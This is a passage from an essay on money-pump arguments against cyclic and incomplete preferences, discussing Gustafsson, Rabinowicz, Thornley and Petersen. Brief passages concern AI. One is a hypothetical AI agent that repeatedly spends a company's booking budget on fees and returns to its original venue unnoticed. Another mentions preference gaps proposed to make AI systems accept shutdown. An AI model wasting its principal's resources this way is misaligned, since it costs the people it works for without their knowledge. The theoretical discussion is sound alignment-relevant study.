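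### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on *separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. At the third offer, the agent compares C with A and ignores its earlier refusals of A- and B. If it could take those refusals into account, it might turn down C because it had made them to keep A.

The argument also assumes that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later. This assumption is a serious problem for the pump with the persistent trader. There, the agent has to predict what it would do after making a choice that backward induction rules out, and an agent that has just made one mistake may well make another.

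Gustafsson gives an example in which this doubt stops the pump. Suppose the agent expects to blunder and end up with C if it accepts the persistent trader's first offer, but to end up with B if it refuses. It prefers B to C, so it refuses and ends up with B without paying anything. The agent's rationality doesn't rule out the blunders, because the agent expects them only after an irrational step.

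The Upfront Money Pump requires much less trust, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. The agent would then still be rational at the third offer and would take C. But it would foresee this at the second offer, where it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational.

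Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. An agent that refused would still be rational at the second offer, where we have just seen that it would take B. But it prefers A- to B, so refusing the first offer was irrational too. The agent therefore needs to stay rational and trust itself only until it makes a mistake. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) also avoid the stronger assumption in a money pump against people who treat bets with known and unknown odds differently.

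### Could the agent have kept A?

An agent loses by every value only if it could have had an outcome that was better by every value. One objection is that the agent could not have kept A. If it had refused to pay at the first offer, its later self would have traded A for B. So its real choice was between A- and B, and A- is better than B by two of its three values.

Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible at the first offer. He criticizes the structure of the agent's preferences, because only that structure prevents the agent from keeping A without paying. This seems right. If a thief were about to take A, paying a dollar to protect it would be an ordinary expense. But here the agent is protecting A from its own next decision, and it would be odd to count that decision as bad luck.

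Gustafsson discusses a subtler objection from Thoma. When we use backward induction, we judge the agent at each moment by what it then wants from the remaining options. When we complain about A-, we judge it by the options open at the start. Each standard is plausible, but Thoma doubts that we can rely on both, because they can conflict. Gustafsson replies that they never conflict for an agent whose preferences fit expected utility theory. If an agent's preferences mean it must violate one of the standards, he thinks the agent is irrational and the argument has succeeded.

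Rabinowicz compares an agent at different times to a married couple who own things jointly but make decisions separately. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. She trades x for y, he trades y for z, and she trades z for x. If they pay for each trade, they end up where they started with less money. Neither has cyclic preferences, and both may know what is going on. He concludes that a person may be exploitable over time without being irrational in any single decision.

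The comparison is imperfect because the husband and wife want different things, while the agent has the same preferences at every offer. Gustafsson makes this point against a similar comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players with opposed interests both do badly. He expects earlier and later selves with identical preferences to cooperate better. Still, the couple's example suggests that the loss is separate from any fault, since both spouses are worse off than if they had kept x, even if neither chose badly.

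### Sticking to a plan

The agent could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do so. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this *resolute choice*. The agent would then keep A and its dollar, which is better than A- by all three values.

The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the agent has A and could trade it for C. C is better than A by values 2 and 3, and the agent is no longer in danger of paying for A. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a plan might keep the agent from trading, and argues that none of them successfully defends cyclic preferences. On the simplest account, the agent follows the plan against its own current preference, which he considers irrational. On another, making the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it now prefers A to C. The agent then avoids the money pump by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what proponents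 of the money-pump argument recommend.

On a third account, the plan makes the agent unable to trade, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that binding yourself this way is an extra option, which the original problem doesn't include. If we include it, we can imagine a case in which its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic. He says a resolute person can still abandon her plan at every step, so her ability to follow it doesn't change the problem she faces. He considers this ability useful, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. People have it to varying degrees, he says, and it tends to be weaker over longer periods.

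At the third offer, keeping A is better by value 1 and worse by values 2 and 3. Neither choice is worse by every value, so comparing them by every value doesn't settle whether the agent should keep to its plan. A resolute agent keeps A and saves a dollar, so resolute choice seems to be a way to escape the pump for an agent that can manage it. The Upfront Money Pump works against agents that have cyclic preferences and also make each choice afresh.

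The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes a different safeguard, self-regulation. The agent avoids, where it can, any step that might lead to an outcome it would not have chosen from the full list. It would never pick A- from a list that included A, so it refuses to pay upfront. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still shows that this refusal is irrational. He also describes a pump that self-regulation doesn't stop.

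In this pump, the agent holds a lottery ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal chances. The trader offers to take $1 and leave it alone. If it refuses, he will wait for the draw and then ask for $2 to swap A for C, B for A or C for B, depending on what it has won. With the scores above, the agent would accept any of these swaps. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves it $2 poorer, with the same chances of A, B and C.

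Paying the $1 is now better by all three values, since the alternative is to pay $2 for the same chances. Yet the agent would have done better by all three to keep its ticket and refuse both offers. Given the full list of outcomes, it wouldn't have chosen either of the two it now expects, so self-regulation gives it no reason to refuse. A resolute agent could still avoid the loss.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

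Perhaps the agent prefers A- to B in general, but prefers B to "A- when I could have kept A". It could then refuse to pay upfront without changing its preferences among the plainly described options.

It is sometimes right to describe outcomes in more detail. Levy discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly when he could go mountaineering and not when he could go to Rome. If we treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, the cycle disappears.

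Levy and Broome both recognize that we can't always count an outcome as new when its alternatives change. If we did, nobody could ever have cyclic preferences, whatever they chose. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same when it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. Maurice can rationally care about cowardice, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money pumped.

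At the last offer in the standard pump, for example, the agent can no longer keep A for free, so that lost chance is a sunk cost. He extends this to the Upfront Money Pump. At the first offer, the agent hasn't yet lost A but predicts that it won't keep it, so it should treat the loss as a cost that will be sunk.

This reply restricts what the agent may care about, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to judge the agent without ruling on its values. Gustafsson acknowledges that the restriction departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory.

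We can answer the objection without it by counting any dislike of being pumped as a fourth value. Values 1 and 3 would then favour A- over B, while values 2 and 4 would favour B. The vote is tied, so majority rule no longer requires the agent to pay. But if the agent pays anyway, it is worse off than with A by all four values.

### Ending up with something better than A

John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump starts with a choice among three branches, each of which leads to one further choice. B- and C- are B and C with a dollar less.

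| Branch | The agent then chooses between | It takes |
|---|---|---|
| First | A- and B | A- |
| Second | B- and C | B- |
| Third | C- and A | C- |

Whichever branch the agent picks, it pays for something it could have had for free on another branch. For instance, if it takes the third branch, it ends up with C-, although it could have had C by taking the second.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't regard this as clear exploitation. If the agent started with A, it may end up with C-, which is 2.1 points worse than A by value 1 but 0.9 points better by each of its other values. By its own majority rule, the agent is then better off. The trader may not be, because he had to give up C to get his dollar.

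But C- is also 0.1 points worse than C by every value, and the agent could have had C. It seems natural to fault the agent for this even if nobody exploited it, but Gustafsson is wary of doing so because the same reasoning would condemn sensible people in some endless series of offers. For example, someone might be able to take one more dollar as often as she likes, but lose everything if she never stops. Whenever she stops, she could have had more, and more money may be better by every value she has.

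However, the Three-Way Money Pump has only two steps. In a finite series without chance events, a person with one consistent ranking who looks ahead will always reach the best outcome available, or one she likes equally well. The agent's loss here therefore still looks like a loss by every value, though to see it we have to compare C- with C rather than with the agent's first holding.

### Doing without predictions

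Dougherty's "deluxe" money pump avoids backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A trader offers her one swap for each preference and charges a small amount for the first. He makes every offer regardless of what she does about the others. Each swap replaces a pint with one she likes better, so she prefers to accept it whatever she decides about the rest. After all three swaps, she again has one pint of each flavour, but less money.

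This works only if Jones's preferences between flavours don't depend on what else she has. Dougherty admits that it doesn't cover someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but not once she has two or more. It also requires that none of her choices affects the others. If accepting the first swap would cause Jones to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should refuse. Dougherty thinks this requirement is met if her preferences stay fixed and she bases her decisions only on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt this, because one choice might still make her less rational in the next.

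## Check that the agent values what it pays and gets nothing for it

So far, a dollar has been worth 0.1 points by each of the agent's three values, but the pump doesn't require this amount to be the same for all three. The next table shows the same three $1 trades with the same scores for A, B and C, but changes how much a dollar is worth by each value.

| Worth of a dollar by values 1, 2 and 3 | Total change after three trades | Result |
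|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | Loss by every value |
| 0.1, 0, 0 | −0.3, 0, 0 | Dominated outcome |
| 0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.3, 0, +0.3 | Neither |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | No loss |

The agent accepts all three trades in every row, because two values favour each trade by a full point and the dollar changes that margin by at most 0.1.

In the second row, one value loses and none gains, which is enough for a money pump as *There are no coherence theorems* describes it. But the agent doesn't prefer A to A minus $3, because it prefers one thing to another only when at least two of its values favour the first, and only value 1 ranks A higher. Gustafsson's argument requires an agent that prefers A to A-, so it doesn't apply to this one. Here, checking the values one at a time finds a loss that we would miss by checking only the agent's overall preferences.

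In the third row, value 3 counts having less money as an improvement. Someone who thinks wealth is bad for her character might hold this value. The agent is worse off by value 1 and better off by value 3, so we can't say whether it has lost without choosing between the two values.

In the last row, the agent will repeat the trades for as long as the trader likes and hand over everything it owns, but by its own values it ends up neither better nor worse off. Gustafsson accepts this. He sees no special connection between money and rationality, and he thinks it isn't irrational to freely lose money if you don't prefer to have more of it.

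### Is there always a small enough payment?

A payment has to be large enough for the agent to mind and small enough that it still accepts the trade. Gustafsson assumes that such a payment exists, in a premise he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. Under this premise, if an agent prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that it likes less than X but still prefers to Y. So there is always some amount, perhaps tiny, that the agent would pay to get X instead of Y. Without this premise, an agent could escape every money pump by preferring never to pay for anything.

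Other writers rely on similar assumptions. *Money pumping* assumes that if even one trade in a circle is an improvement for the agent, the trader can charge a tiny amount for it. In Dougherty's example, the ice-cream seller lets Jones name her own price, as long as she pays something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a stamp dealer can pump a collector only if each swap she prefers is worth some further loss to her, however much she has already paid. A collector who has only her bus fare home left may not meet this condition.

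The assumption can also fail when money can't be divided finely enough. Suppose the smallest coin is worth 1.5 points by every value. A swap gains 1 point by two of the values, so a swap that costs a coin is a loss by all three, and the agent refuses. Its preferences are still cyclic, but this trader can't make it pay. Something similar may happen with apartments. A commenter on *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped* thinks that people often have cyclic preferences between them, but that the costs of switching are usually high enough to stop people from moving in a cycle.

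Gustafsson suggests that the trader could instead make each swap carry only a chance of having to pay. With a 10% chance of losing the coin, the agent loses 0.15 points on average, so it would accept each swap. After three swaps, it is 0.45 points worse off on average by every value. But there is a 73% chance that it ends up with its original item and all its money. Gustafsson acknowledges that this makes the exploitation only probabilistic, although the trader still risks nothing.

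*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that a small enough chance may not exist either, because the trader needs some physical way to produce it. He can produce a chance of about one in a billion by flipping a coin 30 times and charging only if every flip lands heads. But some chances are so small that he would need more flips than anyone could ever make. Whether one in a billion is small enough depends on the agent's preferences, even if it might seem small enough to us for any practical purpose.

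Suppose that by each of an agent's values, money always comes first, and the items matter only when the money is exactly equal. The agent prefers C to A, but it wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a cent to get C. It will keep trading in a circle if the swaps are free, but it never pays for one, so it loses nothing by any of its values.

Gustafsson would still call this agent irrational, because he holds that rational preferences are never cyclic. Whether or not he is right, we find no fault with the agent when we compare outcomes by each of its values. But the agent's preferences between the items affect its choices only when nothing else is at stake, so *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* describes such an agent as almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the items.

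### Charging in something else

An agent that ranks money first among its values might rank its time last, and then the trader could make it wait an hour for each swap. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion about why real money pumps are hard to find, also suggests labour, affection, attention and status as possible payments. The trader doesn't have to profit, because the agent loses the hour even if its wait is of no use to him.

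If the items are divisible, the trader can charge in the items themselves. In *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped*, the agent gets 0.95 units of the next good for each unit it trades away. If it starts with 1 unit, after three trades it has about 0.86 units of the same good. This is a loss by any value that ranks more of that good above less.

However, some of an agent's values may give no weight to what it pays. Suppose the scores in the three-value example are points per unit, so that value 2 gives no points for any amount of A. The agent accepts the three trades and ends with 0.86 units of A. It is then 0.29 points worse off by value 1, 0.14 points worse off by value 3 and equally well off by value 2. This outcome is dominated but isn't a loss by every value. The same is true if the agent starts with B or C, because each item is worth nothing by one of the values.

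The trader may do better by charging the agent two things at once. Take the agent from the third row of the first table, for which a dollar is worth 0.1, 0 and −0.1 points by the three values. Suppose an hour's wait takes away 0, 0.1 and 0.2 points by the same values. Neither charge alone leaves the agent worse off by every value, but paying a dollar and waiting an hour together leave it 0.1 points worse off by each.

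| Charge | Cost by value 1 | Cost by value 2 | Cost by value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| An hour's wait | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Both** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.1** |

If the trader charges both for each swap, the agent ends up 0.3 points worse off by each of its values, as in the original example.

If there are finitely many kinds of charge and the loss from each is proportional to its amount, we can say exactly when such a bundle exists. We write c(i, j) for the loss, by value i, from one unit of charge j, with a negative number for a gain. The trader needs amounts x(j), none of them negative, that make the sum of c(i, j)x(j) over all charges j greater than zero for every value i. No such amounts exist if we can give each value a weight of zero or more, with at least one above zero, so that no charge has a positive weighted loss. Every bundle would then have a weighted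 loss of zero or less, whereas a bundle that was a loss by every value would have a positive one. A standard result about linear inequalities shows that if there are no such weights, some bundle is a loss by every value.

The weights are only a way to test what is possible, and we don't have to believe that any value matters more than another. In the simplest case where the trader fails, nothing he can charge makes the agent better or worse off by one of its values. If we give that value a weight of 1 and the rest 0, no charge has a positive weighted cost. He also fails if two values are exact opposites, so that any loss by one is an equal gain by the other. With equal weights on those two and 0 on the rest, every charge has a weighted cost of zero.

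Once the trader has a suitable bundle, he also has to make it small enough. In the example, each trade gains the agent 1 point by two of its values, so the bundle must be worth less than 1 point by each of those two. He can always do this if he can divide the bundle as finely as he likes.

He might also make the agent risk losing its item altogether, since an agent that wants to trade items at least cares about items. Suppose having no item scores −10 by every value, and in the last trade there is a 1% chance that the agent gives up B and gets nothing. On average, the agent ends up 0.12, 0.10 and 0.11 points worse off by the three values. It would be worse off whatever the exact scores, as long as having A for certain is better by every value than a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of nothing.

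An outcome can be worse by some of an agent's values without being worse by all of them. If the tenant had no flat, she would pay no rent, so she might be better off by the standard of rent. Other agents may refuse any risk of a serious loss, however small. Gustafsson describes a person who prefers two candy bars to one but wouldn't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. She may still be willing to pay a cent for it.

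### What the money would have bought

A payment can leave an agent worse off even by a value that isn't about money, because the agent could have used the money to serve that value. Cash in a drawer doesn't bring the tenant any closer to work, but another $200 a month might get them a flat nearer the office.

Whether a payment is a loss by such a value therefore depends on what the agent would have bought with the money. Suppose the three-value agent would spend each dollar on something that is 0.2 points good by each of values 1 and 2 and 0.1 points bad by value 3. It would make these purchases because they are good by two of its three values. If it pays the trader $3 instead, it ends up 0.6 points worse off by each of values 1 and 2 and 0.3 points better off by value 3. So a payment can be a loss by some values and a gain by another, even if money itself isn't bad by any of them. Similarly,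 if a smoker loses the money she would have spent on a packet of cigarettes, her health may benefit.

However, the agent loses by every value if it could have had an outcome better by every value, whether or not it would have chosen that outcome. If $3 could also buy something that is a gain by all three values, the agent could have kept A and bought that, and it would have been better off by every value. But if it would have spent the $3 on something else, we are partly criticizing how it spends money, not only its trades with the trader.

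Money can also be worthless when there is nothing left to buy. A traveller at the airport may have foreign coins that nobody at home will change. If she wants nothing from the shops, she can pay these coins to trade seats until she is back in her original one, and lose only a little time. If she had made the same payment at the start of her trip, she might have had to go without lunch.

### Using the items and enjoying the trades

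The three items' scores cancelled because we compared only what the agent had at the start and at the end. If the trades take place over weeks, the agent also gets to use each item along the way. Suppose the scores are points per week and the agent trades at the start of each of three weeks, so it has C for the first week, B for the second and A for the third. The table compares this with stopping earlier, again counting each dollar as 0.1 points.

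| What the agent does | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A for three weeks | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trades once and keeps C | −0.1 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Trades twice and keeps B from the second week | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Trades all the way round | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Going all the way round is no longer a loss by every value. It is worse than keeping A by values 1 and 3 but better by value 2, and no other row beats it by all three. It may even be a reasonable compromise, since it gives the same result by each value. Someone who pays to swap holiday homes with friends may be doing much the same thing, and we wouldn't normally say she had wasted her money just because she ended up back in her own home.

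The agent may also want the journey itself. *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes a hypothetical agent that pays to move from city to city in a circle. The agent might have cyclic preferences between the cities, or it might care about travelling rather than where it ends up. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one contributor jokes that toll roads are money pumps, because people pay to drive one way and then pay again to come back.

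In the same discussion, one contributor sees the habitual gambler as someone with inconsistent preferences, who would rather have the money but would also rather take the losing bet. Others reply that the gambler is paying for excitement. One describes his mother, who takes $40 to the casino and plays the slot machines five cents at a time. She comes out ahead about one visit in four and isn't upset when she doesn't, because she went to enjoy herself.

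We could excuse any money pump by saying that the victim enjoyed it. One contributor answers that a real money pump leaves the agent with strictly less than it started with, counting anything intangible. This is the right standard, but we still need to know whether the agent got something intangible or we made it up to explain the payment.

In the three-value example, suppose each trade also gives the agent enjoyment worth e points by every value. The agent keeps that enjoyment when it gets A back, so the total change by each value is 3(e − 0.1). If e is 0.05, the agent is 0.15 points worse off by every value. If e is 0.2, it is 0.3 points better off by every value, because it has bought enjoyment worth more to it than the money it paid.

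One test is to offer the agent the same benefit for less. Another contributor points out that an agent that knowingly pays for something intangible will look for cheaper ways to get it. If the gambler would enjoy the same machine just as much at one cent a game, but keeps paying five, her enjoyment doesn't explain the other four cents. Another test is to offer the swaps in reverse. An agent that simply enjoys swapping should be about as happy to go from A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent in the example would refuse all three of those trades, even for free, so it wants the particular items.

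One contributor remembers an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, realize that he could no longer pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than he had paid. A few months later, he would do much the same again. He had the use of a console in between, so the whole difference in price wasn't a loss. But if he could have rented the same console for the same weeks for less than that difference, he would have had the same games and more money. In that case, buying and selling left him worse off than renting would have by any value that counts money, and better off by none.

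In one fictional example, a swindler's schoolmates freely share their sandwiches with him, and he sells the sandwiches back to them when they are hungry. They end up with the same sandwiches and less money, but they have also had the pleasure of being generous. If they valued that pleasure, they haven't obviously done worse than someone who gives money to a beggar. If they shared only because they didn't expect to be hungry later, they made a mistake about the future, which isn't the same as having cyclic preferences.

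The Upfront Money Pump largely avoids these complications. The agent pays $1 to be left alone with A. It never receives B or C, so it gets no use out of them, and it makes no swaps that it could enjoy. Unless it enjoys paying, it gets only protection from its own later choices.

### Spending someone else's money

An AI agent may handle money only because someone told it to. Suppose a company asks an agent to book a conference venue based on size, location and catering, and lets it spend up to $500 on changing the booking. Each change costs $50. The agent prefers whichever venue is better on most of the three criteria, and its preferences among three venues form a cycle. After three changes, it has its original venue and $150 less.

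If the agent's only instruction about money is to stay within $500, paying the fees doesn't leave it worse off by any of its three standards. It can make ten changes before the money runs out, and the tenth leaves it with a different venue from the one it began with. The company loses whatever part of the $500 it would otherwise have got back, but the agent hasn't failed by its instructions, unless the company's wish to save money is among the agent's values.

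The result would be different if the company also told the agent to keep the fees low. This instruction might give the agent a fourth standard with an equal vote. Each change would then have two standards in favour and two against, so no majority would support it, and the agent would keep its first booking. If the agent used cost only to break ties, it would still make every change and return to its first booking. This outcome would be dominated by never switching, because it would be worse by the standard of cost and equal by the other three.

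The agent would lose by every one of its values only if the fees counted against each of its standards. They might, for example, if the company paid them out of the venue budget, so that each change left less for space, transport and food. Even then, the agent would have to care about the conference, not just about finding a venue that scores well.

*There are no coherence theorems* separates two conclusions drawn from money pumps. Philosophers usually conclude that rational agents must have consistent preferences, while people working on AI safety often conclude that sufficiently advanced AI agents will have them. If the company bears the whole loss, the agent's values give it no reason to change, so the second conclusion needs some other support. The company has a reason to change the agent or its instructions, but can't act on it until it notices the fees.

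## Tell cyclic preferences from incomplete ones

An agent can pay for a series of trades that leads back to its original item even if its preferences aren't cyclic. It may have no preference between the items and accept whatever the trader offers. Like an agent with cyclic preferences, it ends up with its original item and less money. But it could have stopped at any point without going against a preference, so it could have avoided the loss much more easily.

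Suppose the agent in the three-value example stops choosing by majority and now prefers one option to another only if the first is better by at least one value and worse by none. These preferences can't form a cycle. If they did, going all the way round would be a gain by at least one value and a loss by none, even though the agent would end up with the item it started with.

Like the cautious tenant, this agent has a gap wherever its values disagree, and here they disagree about every pair of items. For such an agent, an outcome is dominated exactly when the agent prefers something else it could have had. Judging the agent by its preferences therefore gives the same result as the weaker test.

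### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent of this kind as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. In its example, a committee of two is ordering pizza. One member wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. They will add either topping to a plain cheese pizza. They will also add mushrooms to a pepperoni pizza, but they won't swap either topping for the other.

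For this committee, having no preference means keeping what it has. If it were indifferent, it would be willing to swap back and forth as long as the swaps were free. A trader can't pump it, because any member who would be worse off after a trade vetoes it. However many trades the committee makes, no member ends up worse off than at the start. (The vetoes can also block a series of trades that would leave every member better off, which is a different problem.)

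More than one ranking fits everything the committee prefers, including "cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both" and "cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both". Wentworth objects that either ranking treats the committee as having a hidden preference between the two toppings, when it just prefers to keep whichever one it has.

He also argues the converse, that we can describe any agent with finitely many options and no preference cycles as a committee with vetoes. We choose the members' rankings so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. The pizza example needs two members, and more complicated preferences may need more. Carlsmith's warning about adding structure applies here too, since the members may be only our way of describing the agent.

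A reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested that the parts of a mind more plausibly decide by majority or plurality than by giving each part a veto. Another replied that some parts may be strong enough to block a particular decision, and that these parts, on their own, look like a committee with vetoes. If both are right, the same person might have cyclic preferences about some things and incomplete ones about others.

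### How to recognize a gap

As with the apple and the orange, the practical sign of a gap is that a small sweetening doesn't settle the choice. Suppose an agent has two values and each can block a preference. The options have these scores:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| A- | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 10 |

A scores higher by value 1, and B scores higher by value 2. If we raise A's score by 1 point on each value, it scores 11 and 5, which is still lower than B by value 2, so the agent still has no preference between them. Once we have added 6 points in total, A scores 16 and 10. The agent now prefers A, because it is better than B by value 1 and equal to B by value 2.

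We can use this to tell the kinds of agent apart by their behavior. We give the agent A and offer it B plus a small bonus in exchange. On another occasion, we give it B and offer it A plus a small bonus.

| The agent's attitude | Has A, could have B and a bonus | Has B, could have A and a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers B to A | Accepts | Refuses |
| Is indifferent | Accepts | Accepts |
| Has a gap and keeps what it has | Refuses | Refuses |
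| Has a gap and picks at random | May do either | May do either |

The bonus has to be large enough to make up for the trouble of swapping but too small to outweigh a real preference. To find a cycle among three items, we would test all three pairs. An agent with cyclic preferences would accept one swap and refuse the reverse in every pair, and the swaps it accepted would take it from the first item through the other two and back to the first.

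The sign can mislead us. Suppose, as Gustafsson does, that the coffee drinker forgets about her health and cares only about taste. She is indifferent between a cup with one lump of sugar and a cup with two. If we improve the first cup by giving it three lumps, she is still indifferent, because she can't tell three from two. Her preferences have no gap, and she is indifferent only because she can't taste such small differences. A bonus of another kind would show this, because she would swap either cup for the other if the other came with a dime.

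In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions of rationality under which a test like this reveals incomplete preferences. They add that such tests needn't reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete. The coffee drinker seems to fit this, since her preferences are complete and the test shows that they don't form a single ranking.

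### The single-souring pump

The simplest pump against an agent with a gap is what Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump, which he traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent starts with A, and the trader offers B for it. If the agent refuses, the offers end. If it accepts, the trader offers A- for B. With the scores above, the two trades have these effects:

| Trade | Value 1 | Value 2 |
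|---|---|---|
| A to B | −6 | +6 |
| B to A- | +5 | −7 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** |

An agent that makes both trades ends up worse off by every one of its values. But each trade on its own is better by some values and worse by others, so the agent's preferences permit both trades without requiring either. It could keep A, or take B and stop there. If it tossed a coin over each offer, it would end up with A- only a quarter of the time.

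A money pump is *forcing* if the agent's preferences require each step. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing for an agent that chooses by majority and looks ahead. The single-souring pump is *non-forcing*, because the agent's preferences allow every step but don't require all of them. Gustafsson thinks non-forcing pumps are poor ways to make money, since the trader may end up only swapping B for A. But an agent that might pay for nothing has a problem even if it happens not to pay.

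It is hard to say which of the two trades was the mistake. Rabinowicz uses the same pattern to argue that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. His agent is undecided between two rankings, which match those of value 2 (B, then A, then A-) and value 1 (A, then A-, then B). Each trade is an improvement according to one of the rankings, but A is above A- in both.

Gustafsson disagrees. He thinks that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Otherwise the agent would never have had a reason to choose differently. He blames the first trade. An agent that ends up with A- has a reason to regret giving up A, which it prefers to A-, but no reason to regret giving up B, which it doesn't prefer to A-. He therefore advises keeping A.

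### Never take something worse than what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes strictly less than something it has already turned down. This rule lets it accept the first trade safely. If it swaps A for B and the trader then offers A-, it refuses, because it has turned down A and prefers A to A-. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, since there is a gap in them between B and A-.

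Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent with incomplete preferences from every pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference. He assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, so that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. He also assumes that it knows which offers are coming and can use backward induction. The argument then has two parts:

- The agent always has something left to choose. It can see where each step leads, so it goes on only if at least one of the outcomes ahead is not worse than anything it is turning down.
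- The rule never leaves the agent with a worse option by excluding a better one. Suppose it excludes Y because the agent turned down X and prefers X to Y. If the agent prefers Y to Z, then by transitivity it also prefers X to Z, so the rule excludes Z too.

The first part can fail if the agent lacks foresight. The agent might swap A for B and then find that it has to give up B for either A- or something even worse, both of which the rule would exclude. But it would then have lost because it didn't know what was coming, like the woman who sold her concert ticket.

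The rule is much less helpful to an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose the agent that chooses by majority in the Upfront Money Pump refuses to pay and then refuses B, so that the last offer is C for A. The rule excludes C, because the agent has turned down B and prefers B to C. To follow the rule, the agent would have to keep A, although it prefers C to A by two of its three values. An agent with a gap in its preferences can follow the rule without acting against any preference, as long as it remembers what it turned down.

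In the single-souring pump, an agent that follows Thornley's rule may still end up with B. B is 6 points worse than A by value 1 and 6 points better by value 2, so it is neither a loss by every value nor a dominated outcome. The rule prevents the agent from choosing A- but does not determine whether it takes A or B.

The rule also works where holding on to A would not. Gustafsson discusses a Dual-Souring Money Pump, in which the agent first picks one of two branches. One branch then offers A- or B, and the other offers A or B-. Whichever branch it picks, the agent might pay for something it could have had for free on the other. If it follows Thornley's rule, it takes B on the first branch, because it has turned down A, and takes A on the second, because it has turned down B.

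### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves more general results. Thornley had suggested giving AI systems preference gaps so that they would be willing to shut down, and Wentworth and David Lorell had objected that such gaps lead agents to choose dominated strategies. Petersen set out to show that agents with preference gaps don't have to choose dominated strategies.

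He calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works against it, and *opportunistic* if no non-forcing pump does. When no chance is involved, an agent is unexploitable, even without foresight, if its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

To be opportunistic as well, the agent needs a choice rule, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given what it can still reach. From these, it may pick any plan that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier step. In the single-souring pump, the plans lead to A, B or A-. At the start, the plan that leads to A- is worse than the one that leads to A, so the agent won't take A- later, even when only A- and B remain.

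Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with something it likes less than another outcome it could have had. This holds both for agents that just pick a plan they like and for agents that use backward induction. He proves similar results for problems involving chance. But he shows that backward induction doesn't guarantee this if the agent's version of the rule ignores earlier steps.

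When chance is involved, the agent has to compare whole plans. Suppose a coin decides which of two swaps the trader will offer. If it lands heads, the agent would lose 2 points by value 1 and gain 1 point by value 2 by swapping. If it lands tails, the agent would gain 1 point by value 1 and lose 2 points by value 2. Each swap is worse by one value and better by the other, so the agent could accept either one without taking anything it likes less than what it turned down.

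But if the agent plans to accept whichever swap it is offered, it loses half a point on average by each value. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this if the agent applies it only to the outcomes it is choosing between at the time. An agent that compares plans at the start will see that refusing both swaps is better on average, by both values, than accepting both. It might instead plan to accept after heads and refuse after tails, since its values disagree about that plan too, but then it has to remember the plan.

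This may seem to give the agent complete preferences after all. If it faces many such offers, it can avoid an average loss by both values only by trading one value for the other at a fairly steady rate. Even in the single-souring pump, an agent that has taken B and refuses A- acts just as if it preferred B.

Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it could have picked either, and it didn't need a preference to pick. Similarly, an agent that trades its values off against each other at a steady rate might have settled on another rate at the start.

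The reply is less straightforward if the agent later meets choices it had never considered. He proves that in such cases, when chance is not involved, the rule never closes all the gaps in the agent's preferences, however many choices the agent makes. If the new choices involve no new options, the rule closes none of the gaps.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson thinks that an agent with gaps can be forced to pay, by a longer pump that uses its own caution against it. In the single-souring pump, swapping A for B might lead to A-, which the agent likes less than A, and can't lead to anything it likes more. He therefore thinks the agent is rationally required to keep A, as a precaution. He argues for this in four steps:

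1. It is irrational to make both trades in the single-souring pump.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices is irrational, unless the fault lies in the agent's beliefs or preferences.
3. By separability, choosing A- over B isn't irrational, since the agent doesn't prefer B. The irrational choice must be giving up A.
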